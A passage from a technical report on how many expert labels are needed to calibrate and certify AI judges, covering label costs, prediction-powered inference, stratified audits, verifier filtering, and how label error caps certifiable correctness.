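Afrin and Shihab emphasise the gap between 34% and 9%, but those figures come from different types of correction. Within each type, local labels did better, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. The local corrections also used fewer labels, 16 compared with 24.

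Their theoretical results give a firmer reason to collect labels in the new field. A judge could see the same kind of answers in two fields and give them all the same score, even though 25% are correct in one field and 75% in the other. Without labels, no method can tell the two fields apart, so the probability it reports will be off by at least 25 points in one of them. Comparing the overall share of correct answers in the old and new fields isn't enough either. Half the answers could be correct in both, while the ones the judge rates highly are mostly right in the first field and mostly wrong in the second. In the experiments, the difference in the share of correct answers was only weakly related to whether a correction carried over, and the relation nearly vanished with the second answering model.

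The experiments differ greatly from specialist grading. Both answering models and nearly all the judges were small, no person labelled anything, and fixed rules such as matching the final number mostly decided which answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern, but that evidence covers only one judge and 56 transfers. Platt scaling fitted on another domain made its probabilities worse on average, and 16 local labels improved them.

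Sixteen labels can improve a judge's probabilities, but they can't certify it at 90% agreement. Even if the judge decided all 16 items and agreed with every label, the upper bound on its disagreement rate would be 13.4%. Afrin and Shihab also test what they call a certificate, which can only reject corrections. With 1,024 labels, it rejected only 13% of the corrections that were too inaccurate. They calculate that reducing its sampling margin to 5 points would take at least 1,266 labels per domain. These numbers don't apply to the binomial certificate, which tests a simpler claim with a tighter bound.

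### What a few dozen labels can do

Other recent studies that correct a judge's scores or probabilities also report good results with few labels. A curve with two or three parameters needs few labels because its shape is assumed in advance, whereas the binomial bound assumes nothing about how agreement varies with confidence.

Corrections of this kind don't reduce the number of expert labels a certificate needs. If a correction changes the confidence scores but keeps the items in the same order, the certification procedure can pick out the same groups of items as before, with the same disagreements in each, so coverage doesn't change either. A correction can lower coverage, though, if the laboratory keeps an old threshold. When Afrin and Shihab applied a Platt correction fitted in other domains and kept the threshold at 0.5, coverage fell from 74% to 37%.

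*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of bringing AI judges' 1-to-5 scores closer to human ratings, using judges that included GPT-5 and Kimi K3. Most of the gain came early. For methods that fit all their labels at once, ten times as many labels reduced the average error by only 4.3%. Stopping after 100 or 200 labels worked better than five rules for detecting when the scores had stopped improving. After 200 labels, the error was typically 5% to 6% above the lowest that the same run reached.

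But the error was still large when it levelled off. Even with the best methods, the corrected score matched the human score exactly on only about 57% of items. The correlation between the judge's ranking of answers and the human ranking stayed at 0.49 after correction. A hundred labels may be enough to learn a judge's scoring habits, such as being too generous, but they don't make the judge better at telling good answers from bad ones.

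Subasic and colleagues found that the dataset mattered more than the method, the judge or the number of labels. No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where the marking criteria change from item to item. They recommend a separate correction for each task or set of criteria, which is practical when each correction takes about a hundred labels. Following the same advice for certificates would take many more labels.

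Li (2026) reports in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that larger panels of judges need fewer labels. On RewardBench, a set of paired answers, a corrected panel of 104 judges reached an average log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300. Log loss penalises confident wrong predictions. Li argues that even a judge that is right only 30% of the time is useful, because reversing its verdicts makes it right 70% of the time. Results improved sharply at around 30 labels, but only with one type of correction, so 30 isn't a general minimum.

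Li's losses are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures in the same paper. Each wrong verdict has a log loss of at least 0.69. On JudgeBench, another of the benchmarks, the corrected panel's average loss was 0.016, so at most 2.3% of its verdicts could be wrong, yet the panel was wrong on 26% before the correction. Rescaling one combined score would not normally fix so many errors. Possibly, nearly all the items had the same correct label, which the correction could learn from a few dozen examples. Until someone explains the gap, 75 labels is a poor figure to plan with.

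Li also describes an optional last step that does have a guarantee. It uses separate labels to produce a set of possible verdicts for each item, and the set contains the correct verdict at least 90% of the time on average. When the panel is unsure, the set can contain both verdicts, which is always correct but gives the user no information. Those items count as successes under the guarantee, so it doesn't limit the error rate on items where the panel gives a single verdict.

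Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, asked how complex a method for combining judges' verdicts can be when only a small set of labels is available. One approach gives each judge a weight. Another keeps a table of how often each pattern of verdicts goes with each label, which can capture cases where two judges are informative only together. With seven judges and two possible verdicts, the full table has 128 cells, and 100 labels would leave many of them empty. They tested panels of up to seven judges on four benchmarks with 20 to 800 labels. Simple combinations had lower squared error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11 of the 20. The table did better on artificial data in which the correct label depended on six judges jointly, but only once there were enough labels to fill its cells.

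The budgets of 20 to 800 count only the labels used to fit the combination. On LLMBar, a benchmark of how well answers follow instructions, the smallest budget was 20 labels, with another 100 used to order the judges and 100 more to choose among the fitted combinations. For a moderate budget, Zhu and colleagues suggest splitting the labels 1:2:1 between ordering, fitting and choosing.

None of those labels can then be used for the certificate. If the chemistry laboratory used 100 labels to build a panel, it would still need about 360 new ones to certify the panel under the assumptions above.

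## What do expert labels cost, and how is a fixed budget best spent?

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $120,000 to produce, not counting the salary of one of its creators. The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Each question took roughly two hours of paid time: 30 minutes to write, 15 minutes for each of two expert checks, and 20 minutes for each of three attempts by non-experts.

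Labeling a pair of answers is similar to one of those expert checks. If a chemist takes 15 minutes per label at $100 an hour, each label costs $25, so $12,500 buys 500 labels. Longer tasks cost more to label. The GDPval experts took over an hour per comparison, so at the same wage $12,500 would pay for fewer than 125.

An AI judge costs far less per label than an expert, but the saving is smaller if it can replace experts on only part of the work. In an invented example, clinicians charge $9 to grade an answer on 11 criteria, and an AI judge costs 12 cents but matches the clinicians on only 4 of them. If every criterion takes a clinician equally long and the AI judge takes over only those 4, the cost falls by about 36%, compared with 99% if it could take over all 11.

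Experts are sometimes scarce. Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, describe an acute shortage of people who can assess code in old languages such as COBOL. According to *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, adding newer models gets harder over time because the original experts are no longer available. A laboratory that expects to test another judge next year therefore has reason to label some spare pairs while it still has its chemists. Many developers use very few experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, of which 13 used no experts to validate the judge, and the median number of experts was three.

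### One label on 500 pairs, or three on 166

For the same $12,500, the laboratory could have three chemists label each of 166 pairs and use the majority verdict, but fewer pairs mean more sampling error. If the judge disagrees with the labels on 10% of pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points with 500 pairs and 4.6 with 166.

But a majority verdict has less label error. If each chemist mislabels a share e of pairs, independently of the others, the majority of three mislabels

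e₃ = 3e² − 2e³

The HealthBench disagreements imply that each physician mislabels about 13% of pairs. At that rate, a majority of three would be wrong on 4.6% of pairs, so the extra labels would add 2 points to the margin but reduce label error by 8 points.

The table shows the effect on a certificate with a 90% target and δ = 0.1. The judge decides 56% of the pairs and is wrong on 3% of those, and all errors are independent. In the last column, two chemists label each pair and a third labels only the pairs they disagree on. This gives the same majority verdicts as three labels per pair, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree, but the budget now covers 224 to 247 pairs.

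| Label error per chemist | Chance of passing: 500 pairs, one label | 166 pairs, three labels | Third label only after a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | 94% | 97% |
| 5% | 51% | 87% | 94% |
| 13% | under 0.1% | 31% | 29% |

One label per pair is the best plan only if the chemists hardly ever make mistakes. With 5% label error, it is clearly better to have two chemists label each pair and call in a third only when they disagree. This plan does slightly worse in the last row because the number of permitted disagreements rises in steps. With 13% label error, a judge that is right 97% of the time usually fails under every plan.

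One label per pair is better than three if the laboratory only wants to estimate the judge's accuracy and already knows how often its chemists are wrong, because it can correct the estimate for label error. With 13% label error and a judge that is wrong on 5% of pairs, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 2.3 percentage points for 500 pairs labelled once and 2.5 points for 166 pairs labelled three times. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt, that under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones if the budget is large enough.

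In practice the laboratory has to estimate the chemists' error rate too. If it labels 400 pairs once and has a second chemist relabel 100 of them to measure that rate, the standard error rises to almost 4 points. With three labels per pair, the standard error stays at about 2.5 points, because every pair helps to estimate how often the chemists are wrong.

### When cheap labels lose at any quantity

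Jung and colleagues paid crowdworkers $15 an hour. At that rate, a 15-minute label costs $3.75, and $12,500 buys 3,333 labels. That many labels nearly eliminate sampling error, but not the errors that crowdworkers share.

Suppose those shared errors shift the judge's measured disagreement rate by b. A sample of n expert labels has a standard error of

√( r(1 − r) / n )

where r is the judge's true rate of disagreement with experts. Once this is smaller than b, the expert sample gives a better estimate on average than any number of crowdworker labels. With 500 chemist labels and r = 10%, the standard error is 1.3 points, so crowdworkers lose if their shared errors shift the result by more than that.

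In the dietetics comparisons of Szymanski and colleagues, the judge agreed with lay users 80% of the time and with dietitians 64% of the time, so b is 16 points, r is 36%, and the break-even point is n = 9. Ten labels from dietitians, for about $250, would therefore give a better estimate of how often the judge agrees with dietitians than any number of lay labels. The study was small, so the gap is uncertain, but even if it were only 4 points, 145 expert labels would be enough to do better than lay labels.

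### How many raters per item?

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide a fixed number of human ratings between items and raters. It uses a simulator fitted to five sets of ratings, covering toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensive text and tweets about jobs. For each item, the simulator draws a spread of human answers. One simulated model answers according to that spread, and another answers according to a version with added noise. The study tests whether a given set of human ratings reliably shows that the first model is better, using totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings and between 1 and 500 raters per item.

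The best way to divide a rating budget between items and raters depended on the measure. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that many items with a few raters each worked best for accuracy against the majority vote. Fewer items with many more raters each worked best for total variation, which compares the full spread of the model's answers with the spread of human answers. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the cheapest sufficient design almost always had more than ten raters per item.

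A laboratory shouldn't conclude that it needs ten chemists per pair. That would leave it with 50 pairs, of which the judge might decide 28. To pass at 90%, the judge would have to match the chemists on all 28. Like accuracy, a certificate counts matches with one verdict per item, so it also favours many items. The five datasets also mostly record opinions, and someone who finds a comment toxic when most people don't isn't necessarily wrong, while a chemist who overlooks the peroxides has made a mistake.

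The best number of ratings per item also depends on the study's goal. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each of n documents ranked systems more consistently than two ratings on each of n/2. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison between two models more reproducible. The best number also depends on whether the analysis tracks each rater's habits across items or treats raters as interchangeable. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), tracking these habits raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 on one dataset and from 40 to 100 on another.

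Different chemists can label different pairs. Omar and colleagues simulated their test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator, and found that the pass rates barely changed when each annotator labelled only a few items, or even one. Panels of three made the best use of the labels. A laboratory could therefore spread the work over many specialists who each have an hour to spare.

### Correcting cheap labels with a few expert ones

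Cheap labels can still save expert time if experts check a random sample of them. The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse in detail. Suppose the laboratory wants to know how often its judge disagrees with chemists on 10,000 pairs that the judge has decided:

1. It gets a cheap label for every pair, from a crowdworker or a second AI model.
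2. It draws 200 of the pairs at random, and chemists label them.
3. On the other 9,800 pairs, the judge disagrees with the cheap labels 12% of the time.
4. On the 200 pairs, the judge disagrees with the cheap labels 13% of the time and with the chemists 18% of the time. The cheap labels therefore understate the disagreement by about 5 points.
5. The corrected estimate is 12% + 5% = 17%.

In symbols, let s be 1 if the judge disagrees with the chemist on a pair and 0 otherwise, and let s̃ be the same for the cheap label. With N pairs that have only cheap labels and n that have both,

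estimate = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

The estimate is correct on average however bad the cheap labels are, because the second term removes their average error. But bad labels make that term vary a lot from sample to sample, which can make the estimate less precise than one from the 200 expert labels alone. A refined version weights the cheap labels according to how well they track the expert labels. With the best weight, it is never less precise than using expert labels alone. However, the laboratory has to estimate that weight, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can add substantial uncertainty when there are few expert labels. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 expert labels.

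The correction is valid only if the chemists label a sample of pairs drawn at random or with known probabilities. If they choose pairs that look interesting, the 5-point correction applies to pairs of that kind and not to the other 9,800. For samples that were not random, *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan et al., 2026) offers a method that remains valid if the laboratory has a good model of either the human ratings or how the pairs were selected.

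The laboratory also has to tune any AI labeller on separate data and should be careful about reusing a correction. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that sharing one calibration set between two models being compared can make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence.

Prediction-powered inference estimates an average, so the laboratory can't use it to decide which verdicts to trust. The exact binomial bound used for the certificate doesn't apply to the corrected estimate, so the laboratory would need a different confidence bound. The usual approximations are least reliable when there are few expert labels.

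### Why the saving rarely exceeds half

With unlimited cheap labels, the correction saves a share ρ² of the expert labels, where ρ is the correlation between s and s̃. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can save more than half of the expert labels if the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

Their theory also covers cheap labels from crowdworkers. In the chemistry case, the system under evaluation is the AI judge itself, so the limit applies whenever the cheap labeller is no better at chemistry than the judge. The table assumes a judge that is right on 90% of pairs, with two possible verdicts per pair. It shows how many expert labels would match the precision of 500 expert labels without any cheap ones:

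| Cheap labeller | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| Right on 98%, errors independent of the judge's | 96 |
| Right on 90%, never wrong on the same pairs as the judge | 278 |
| Right on 90%, errors independent of the judge's | 305 |
| Right on 90%, half of its errors shared with the judge | 401 |
| Right on 70%, errors independent of the judge's | 468 |

The second row shows where the factor of two comes from. If the judge and the cheap labeller are wrong equally often but never on the same item, each is responsible for half of their disagreements, so a disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong. Shared errors make matters worse, because the cheap labeller then agrees with the judge's mistakes.

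The theorem assumes that each verdict is scored as right or wrong, that the expert labels come from a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. A somewhat weaker version holds when the cheap labeller gives a graded score. The limit doesn't apply when the cheap labeller is better than the system under evaluation, as in the first row. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues saved more than half of the expert labels only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. A current frontier model could therefore save many expert labels when evaluating an old or small model, but not when evaluating its successor.

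A judge with a high agreement rate still needs correction. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the true scores 85% of the time can put a model's average score 15 points too high or too low. If it overrates one model and underrates another, it can reverse their order unless they are more than 30 points apart.

Cheap labels may cost more than they save. Suppose the cheap labeller is right on 90% of pairs and its errors are independent of the judge's. If its labels cost $3.75 each, the best split of $12,500 between cheap and expert labels gives the same precision as about 478 expert labels, so the laboratory would do better to spend the whole budget on 500 expert labels. If an AI labeller of the same quality costs 12 cents per label, the best split gives the same precision as about 736 expert labels. If the AI labeller instead shares half of its errors with the judge, which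 is quite possible for two language models, that number falls to about 582.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests not using an AI judge if ρ² is below 0.2. In the table, the labeller that shares half of its errors with the judge is just below that threshold. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, found a case where cheap labels added little. It supplemented 200 human-labelled samples with verdicts from an AI judge that often accepted wrong answers, and concluded that many such verdicts can't replace even a modest amount of human labelling.

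### Choosing which pairs the chemists see

It is tempting to send the chemists mostly pairs on which the judge is unsure, because that is where it makes most mistakes. The laboratory can do this if it knows each pair's chance of selection and corrects for it. Suppose the judge has low confidence on 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs and high confidence on the rest, and chemists label 250 from each group. They find 75 mistakes among the low-confidence pairs (30%) and 10 among the others (4%). The raw mistake rate is 85 in 500, or 17%. Weighting each group by its share of the workload gives the right figure:

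0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 4% = 6.6%

In this example, the even split gives a standard error of 1.15 points, slightly worse than the 1.11 from drawing 500 pairs from the whole workload. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size, with 50 for the low-confidence group and 450 for the high-confidence group, lowers the standard error to 1.05. The high-confidence group is nine times as large, so uncertainty about its mistake rate matters most.

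Choi and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They grouped 8,000 answers by the model's stated confidence, and in each audit they revealed whether 200 of the answers were correct. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points when each group got the same number of labels and 2.46 when larger groups got proportionally more. A plain random sample of 200 would give an error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence with proportional labels needed roughly a fifth fewer labels for the same error. This worked even though the models' confidence was badly inflated, because the method uses confidence only to sort answers into groups.

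A certificate needs a statistical bound as well as a good estimate. The simple binomial bound assumes that all pairs had the same chance of selection, so a weighted sample needs a different one. Choi and colleagues offer a bound that makes no assumptions about the mistakes, but it is conservative. It requires about 600 labels with proportional allocation, a 5-point margin and a 10% chance of error.

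*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, reports larger gains for the related goal of measuring agreement between judge and humans. It compares seven ways of choosing items for human labelling, the best of which improved the precision of the agreement measure by up to 41% relative to random sampling. As with any such method, the laboratory must be able to correct for how the items were chosen before it makes a claim about the whole workload.

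The other approach that Choi and colleagues studied is LLM-assisted auditing, where a second model, the verifier, marks each answer as right or wrong and people measure the verifier's error rates. Let q be the share of answers that it accepts, t the share of right answers that it accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The true accuracy is then

(q − f) / (t − f)

The estimate divides by the difference between the rates at which the verifier accepts right and wrong answers, so the closer those rates are, the more it magnifies any error in q. On MMMU-Pro, which adds images to the questions, GPT-5.5 as verifier accepted 84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Dividing by the difference, 0.44, more than doubles any error in q.

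Choi and colleagues tested 56 model-verifier pairings on each benchmark. Measuring the verifier's error rates took fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only 6 pairings on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. The largest saving, about 31% of the labels, came when GPT-5.5 checked the small and much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct check. Weighted prediction-powered inference limits this kind of loss because it gives little weight to an uninformative verifier.

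At $25 a label, all six savings would cover the cost of running the verifier, since the highest break-even price was $21.55. But the calculation leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure f. When a model is right 95% of the time, experts have to check about 20 answers to find one wrong one.

### Filtering candidates before expert review

Experts also spend time after calibration reviewing the items that the judge passes to them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) study an extreme case in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. AI systems can produce many candidate solutions to a research problem, but few are valid, and an expert must confirm a solution before it counts. An AI verifier rejects some candidates and passes the rest to experts.

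The two kinds of mistake have different costs. If the verifier passes an invalid solution, an expert wastes time on it. If it rejects a valid one, a discovery may be lost. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on F, the share of valid solutions that the verifier rejects, and try to maximise T, the share of invalid solutions that it rejects. If a share p of candidates is valid, the number of expert reviews for each valid solution found is

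1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / ( p(1 − F) )

Their system, OSVerify, is based on the idea that checking a suspected error is easier than finding one. It works in four steps:

1. A model splits the solution in two, then splits each half again, unless a part is too small to divide.
2. A model looks for errors in the whole solution and in each part, always with the full text in view.
3. A validator checks each suspected error 16 times and classes it as unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
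4. OSVerify rejects the solution if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error reaches a threshold.

Nie and colleagues also trained a version of the validator on errors from problems with known solutions. They compared both versions with voting, in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times and the score is the share of rejections. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method rejects when it may wrongly reject at most 5% of valid ones. They chose a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems beyond a verifier's ability.

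| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | With trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition problems) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (recent competition problems) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On average, OSVerify left experts 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than voting did, and the trained validator left 57% fewer. With GPT-5-mini, the gains were smaller on Hard2Verify, where voting already rejected 83% of invalid solutions.

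The amount of expert review a filter saves depends on how rare valid solutions are. Suppose one candidate in 20 is valid and each filter performs as it did on the research problems. For each valid solution, experts would review 20 candidates without a filter, about 13.8 with voting, 9.4 with OSVerify and 8.5 with the trained validator. If a review takes an hour, OSVerify saves more than four hours per valid solution compared with voting. However, Nie and colleagues counted candidates and did not measure experts' hours, and the invalid solutions that pass a filter may take longer than average to refute.

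The main results are probably somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for testing. They also ran a fairer check with 100 other valid Putnam solutions. With a 5% limit and δ = 0.10, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting could reject nothing. OSVerify's 4% error rate on valid solutions is within the limit, but with only 50 of them the true rate could be around 10%.

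Another weakness of the Putnam test is that a verifier could score well by detecting differences in style, since the valid solutions are official ones and language models wrote the invalid ones. This can't explain the gains on Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the valid and the invalid solutions.

Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with stronger models on current mathematics. It found mistakes, which experts confirmed, in all 11 OpenAI preprints they examined, although the main conclusions survived revision. It checked proofs of three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a large research effort connecting number theory with other areas of mathematics, and experts later confirmed those proofs. These cases show that OSVerify can find errors that matter to specialists, but not how many valid proofs it would reject.

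Calibrating such a filter can take a lot of expert time. Guaranteeing with δ = 0.10 that it loses at most 5% of valid solutions requires at least 45 valid examples. If one candidate in 20 is valid, experts would have to review about 900 candidates to find them. Using published solutions would take far less expert time, provided the filter treats them the same way as valid AI-written solutions.

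## Do expert labels only raise the ceiling?

Chemists will label the calibration set more accurately than crowdworkers, so a certificate based on their labels can support a stronger claim about correctness. The chemists' own accuracy still sets a ceiling on that claim. If they get a fifth of the pairs wrong, a judge that never makes a mistake will appear to be wrong on a fifth of the pairs. For correctness, raising this ceiling is roughly all that expert labels do. But they can also lower the judge's measured agreement and change which judge passes, and a laboratory has some ways to get past the experts' limit.

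### From agreement to correctness

Suppose the judge disagrees with the chemists on at most a share α of the pairs it decides, and the chemists are wrong on at most a share ε of the same pairs. Whenever the judge agrees with the chemists and the chemists are right, the judge is right too. It can therefore be wrong only where it disagrees with them or where they are wrong, and those pairs make up at most α + ε of the total:

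P(judge is right) ≥ 1 − α − ε

With α = 10% and ε = 5%, the judge is right on at least 85% of the pairs it decides.

The bound is highest when the judge agrees with the chemists on every pair, and that maximum, 1 − ε, is the ceiling on correctness. If crowdworkers are wrong on 30% of pairs and chemists on 5%, switching to chemists raises this ceiling from 70% to 95%.

A perfect judge can't reach the ceiling, because it disagrees with the chemists whenever they are wrong. It agrees with them on exactly 1 − ε of pairs, so α can't be smaller than ε, and the highest correctness rate the laboratory can certify for it is 1 − 2ε. If the chemists are wrong on 5% of pairs, the laboratory can certify only that the perfect judge is correct at least 90% of the time. At 13% label error, the rate implied by the physicians' disagreements in HealthBench, the judge would agree with the labels on 87% of pairs,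 and the laboratory could certify only 74% correctness.

The laboratory also has to estimate ε on the decided pairs specifically, since chemists may find these easier or harder to label than the rest. Suppose a more thorough review of 100 labels on decided pairs finds five wrong. With δ = 0.1, the upper bound on ε is 9.1%. Together with a certificate for 90% agreement, this supports a claim of about 81% correctness. The chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong can be as high as 20%.

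### The better judge and the copying judge

The inequality gives a minimum, and the judge may be much better than that. Suppose each pair has two possible verdicts and the chemists are right on 80% of pairs. If a judge is right on 98% and its mistakes are independent of theirs, it agrees with them when both are right or both are wrong:

0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 78.8%

The laboratory has set a target of 85% agreement:

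| Judge | Correct | Agrees with chemists | Meets 85% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 80% | No |
| Right on 98%, independent mistakes | 98% | 78.8% | No |
| Makes half of the chemists' mistakes and no others | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Copies the chemists | 80% | 100% | Yes |

The two best judges fail the target and the two worst meet it. More labels would only make the best judges more certain to fail. Any judge that meets the target must make mistakes. The chemists are wrong on 20% of pairs and the judge disagrees with them on at most 15%, so it repeats their mistake on at least 5%. If a developer tunes a perfect judge to agree with these labels, each percentage point of agreement gained lowers its accuracy by one point.

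Collecting several labels per pair would help if the chemists make their mistakes independently. The majority label from three chemists would then be right on 89.6% of pairs, and the judge with 98% accuracy would agree with it on 88.0%, enough to meet the target.

Models seem to have copied their raters when classifying EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity. Studies have found that experts agree with one another on 82% to 88% of these recordings, and researchers had expected models to score within that range. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that models can exceed it on a dataset called TUAB. One team of raters labelled TUAB, and a model can learn to replicate that team's judgement. On a related dataset, AutoTUAB, the study's models only approached the upper end of the range.

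The idea that agreement between people limits what a model can achieve is older than AI judges. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), which compared human and automatic labels of tweets in 13 languages, proposed that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. For Albanian and Spanish, both the classifiers' performance and the annotators' agreement were barely better than chance.

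The rate at which two experts agree is too low a limit for AI judges. Two chemists who are each right on 80% of pairs and err independently agree with each other on only 68%, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 80%. The laboratory can treat agreement above 80% as a warning sign. If its chemists agree on 68% of pairs and a judge matches their labels on 90%, the judge is probably repeating some of their mistakes. A less worrying explanation is that the labels came from the better of two very unequal chemists.

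### When expert labels lower agreement

Switching from crowdworker labels to expert labels can lower the highest agreement that any judge achieves. Suppose crowdworkers pick the longer answer in 95% of pairs, regardless of content, and the longer answer is correct in 60% of pairs. Chemists pick the correct answer in 90% of pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated to length.

| Judge | Agrees with crowdworkers | Agrees with chemists | Correct |
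|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 95% | 58% | 60% |
| Always right | 59% | 90% | 100% |

A judge could pass a 93% target by measuring length if crowdworkers supplied the labels, but even a perfect judge would fail it if chemists did. Crowdworkers would also agree with one another on about 90% of pairs, compared with only 82% for chemists, so a laboratory that chose its labellers by agreement would choose the crowdworkers.

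The studies by Szymanski, Kumar and their colleagues showed that a judge may agree with experts less or more than with laypeople, so a change in the agreement rate doesn't show whether the labels have improved. Switching to expert labels always changes whose agreement the certificate describes. In the example above, that reverses the laboratory's choice of judge, which matters more than the five-point difference in the highest agreement.

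### Abstaining where the experts are unreliable

An average label error of 20% can hide large differences between items. Suppose the chemists are right on 95% of pairs in one half of the workload, mostly standard reactions, and on 65% in the other half. The judge is still right on 98% of pairs in both halves, with independent mistakes:

| Part of the workload | Chemists right | Judge right | Agreement |
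|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 95% | 98% | 93.2% |
| Second half | 65% | 98% | 64.4% |
| Everything | 80% | 98% | 78.8% |

If the judge decides only the first half of the pairs, its coverage is halved, but it can meet a 90% target that it could not meet on all of them. With ε at 5% on the pairs it decides, a 90% certificate supports a claim of at least 85% correctness.

With 500 labelled pairs, about 250 of them in the first half, this judge would pass a single test at 90% roughly two times in three. The confidence score also has to separate the halves well, because if a fifth of the decided pairs come from the second half, agreement falls to 87.4% and the judge misses the target.

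A score that measures only the judge's confidence that it is correct wouldn't separate them, because this judge is equally accurate on both. The score has to predict whether the chemists will agree, and Jung and colleagues use simulated annotators for this purpose.

In this example, abstention makes the judge easier to certify but not more accurate. It also sends the second half of the workload to chemists who are right on 65% of those pairs, although the judge would have been right on 98%. The laboratory has no evidence that the judge would be this accurate, so passing those pairs on may still be the responsible choice.

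### Correcting for known label error

If the laboratory knows how often its chemists are wrong, it can correct for it. Choi and colleagues, whose main analysis treats human labels as correct, show in an appendix that their formula for an AI verifier also works for a human one. Suppose a chemist reviews the judge's verdicts, of which a share θ are truly right, and accepts a share s of the right ones and a share f of the wrong ones. The overall share accepted is then

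r = sθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (r − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.9, f = 0.2 and r = 0.62, θ is 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. The chemist's raw figure of 62% is slightly too high because wrongly accepted verdicts (8% of the total) outnumber wrongly rejected ones (6%). If a judge were right on 95% of pairs, the same chemist would accept 86.5% of its verdicts. At these error rates, the raw figure is too high for judges that are right less than two-thirds of the time and too low for better ones.

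The correction also recovers the accuracy of the better judge in the earlier table. If chemists are right on 80% of pairs, independently of the judge, then s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, so 78.8% agreement implies an accuracy of (0.788 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 98%.

The formula gives 133% for the judge that copies the chemists, and the laboratory can at least tell from this impossible figure that the mistakes aren't independent. But suppose another judge shares half of the chemists' mistakes and makes an equal number of its own. It is right on 80% of pairs and also agrees with the chemists on 80%, so the formula gives an accuracy of 100%, and nothing in that result would alert the laboratory to the problem.

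The rates s and f usually have to come from an adjudicated set, in which the laboratory has established the correct verdicts by a better method. Suppose it has adjudicated verdicts on 100 right and 100 wrong decisions, plus ordinary labels on another 500. In the example with θ = 0.60, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 4.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the uncorrected one. Unlimited ordinary labels would only reduce it to 3.4 points, because s and f would still be uncertain.

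If those 200 adjudicated verdicts were a random sample, the laboratory could estimate the judge's accuracy from them alone with a standard error of about 3.5 points. The correction is therefore worth the effort mainly when the laboratory can reuse s and f for several judges. Reusing them carries the risk Fiedler warns of when models share a calibration, because a chemist may spot one model's mistakes more reliably than another's.

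Without such a set, one label per pair can't determine the judge's accuracy. An acceptance rate of 62% is consistent with an accuracy of 60% at the rates above, 74% if s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, or 40% if s = 0.95 and f = 0.4.

Several labels per pair can replace the adjudicated set under further assumptions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes the classic method, introduced by Dawid and Skene in 1979, which estimates the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together. Its basic form assumes that annotators err independently given the correct label. If the chemists share a misconception, the method will estimate their shared wrong answer as the correct label.

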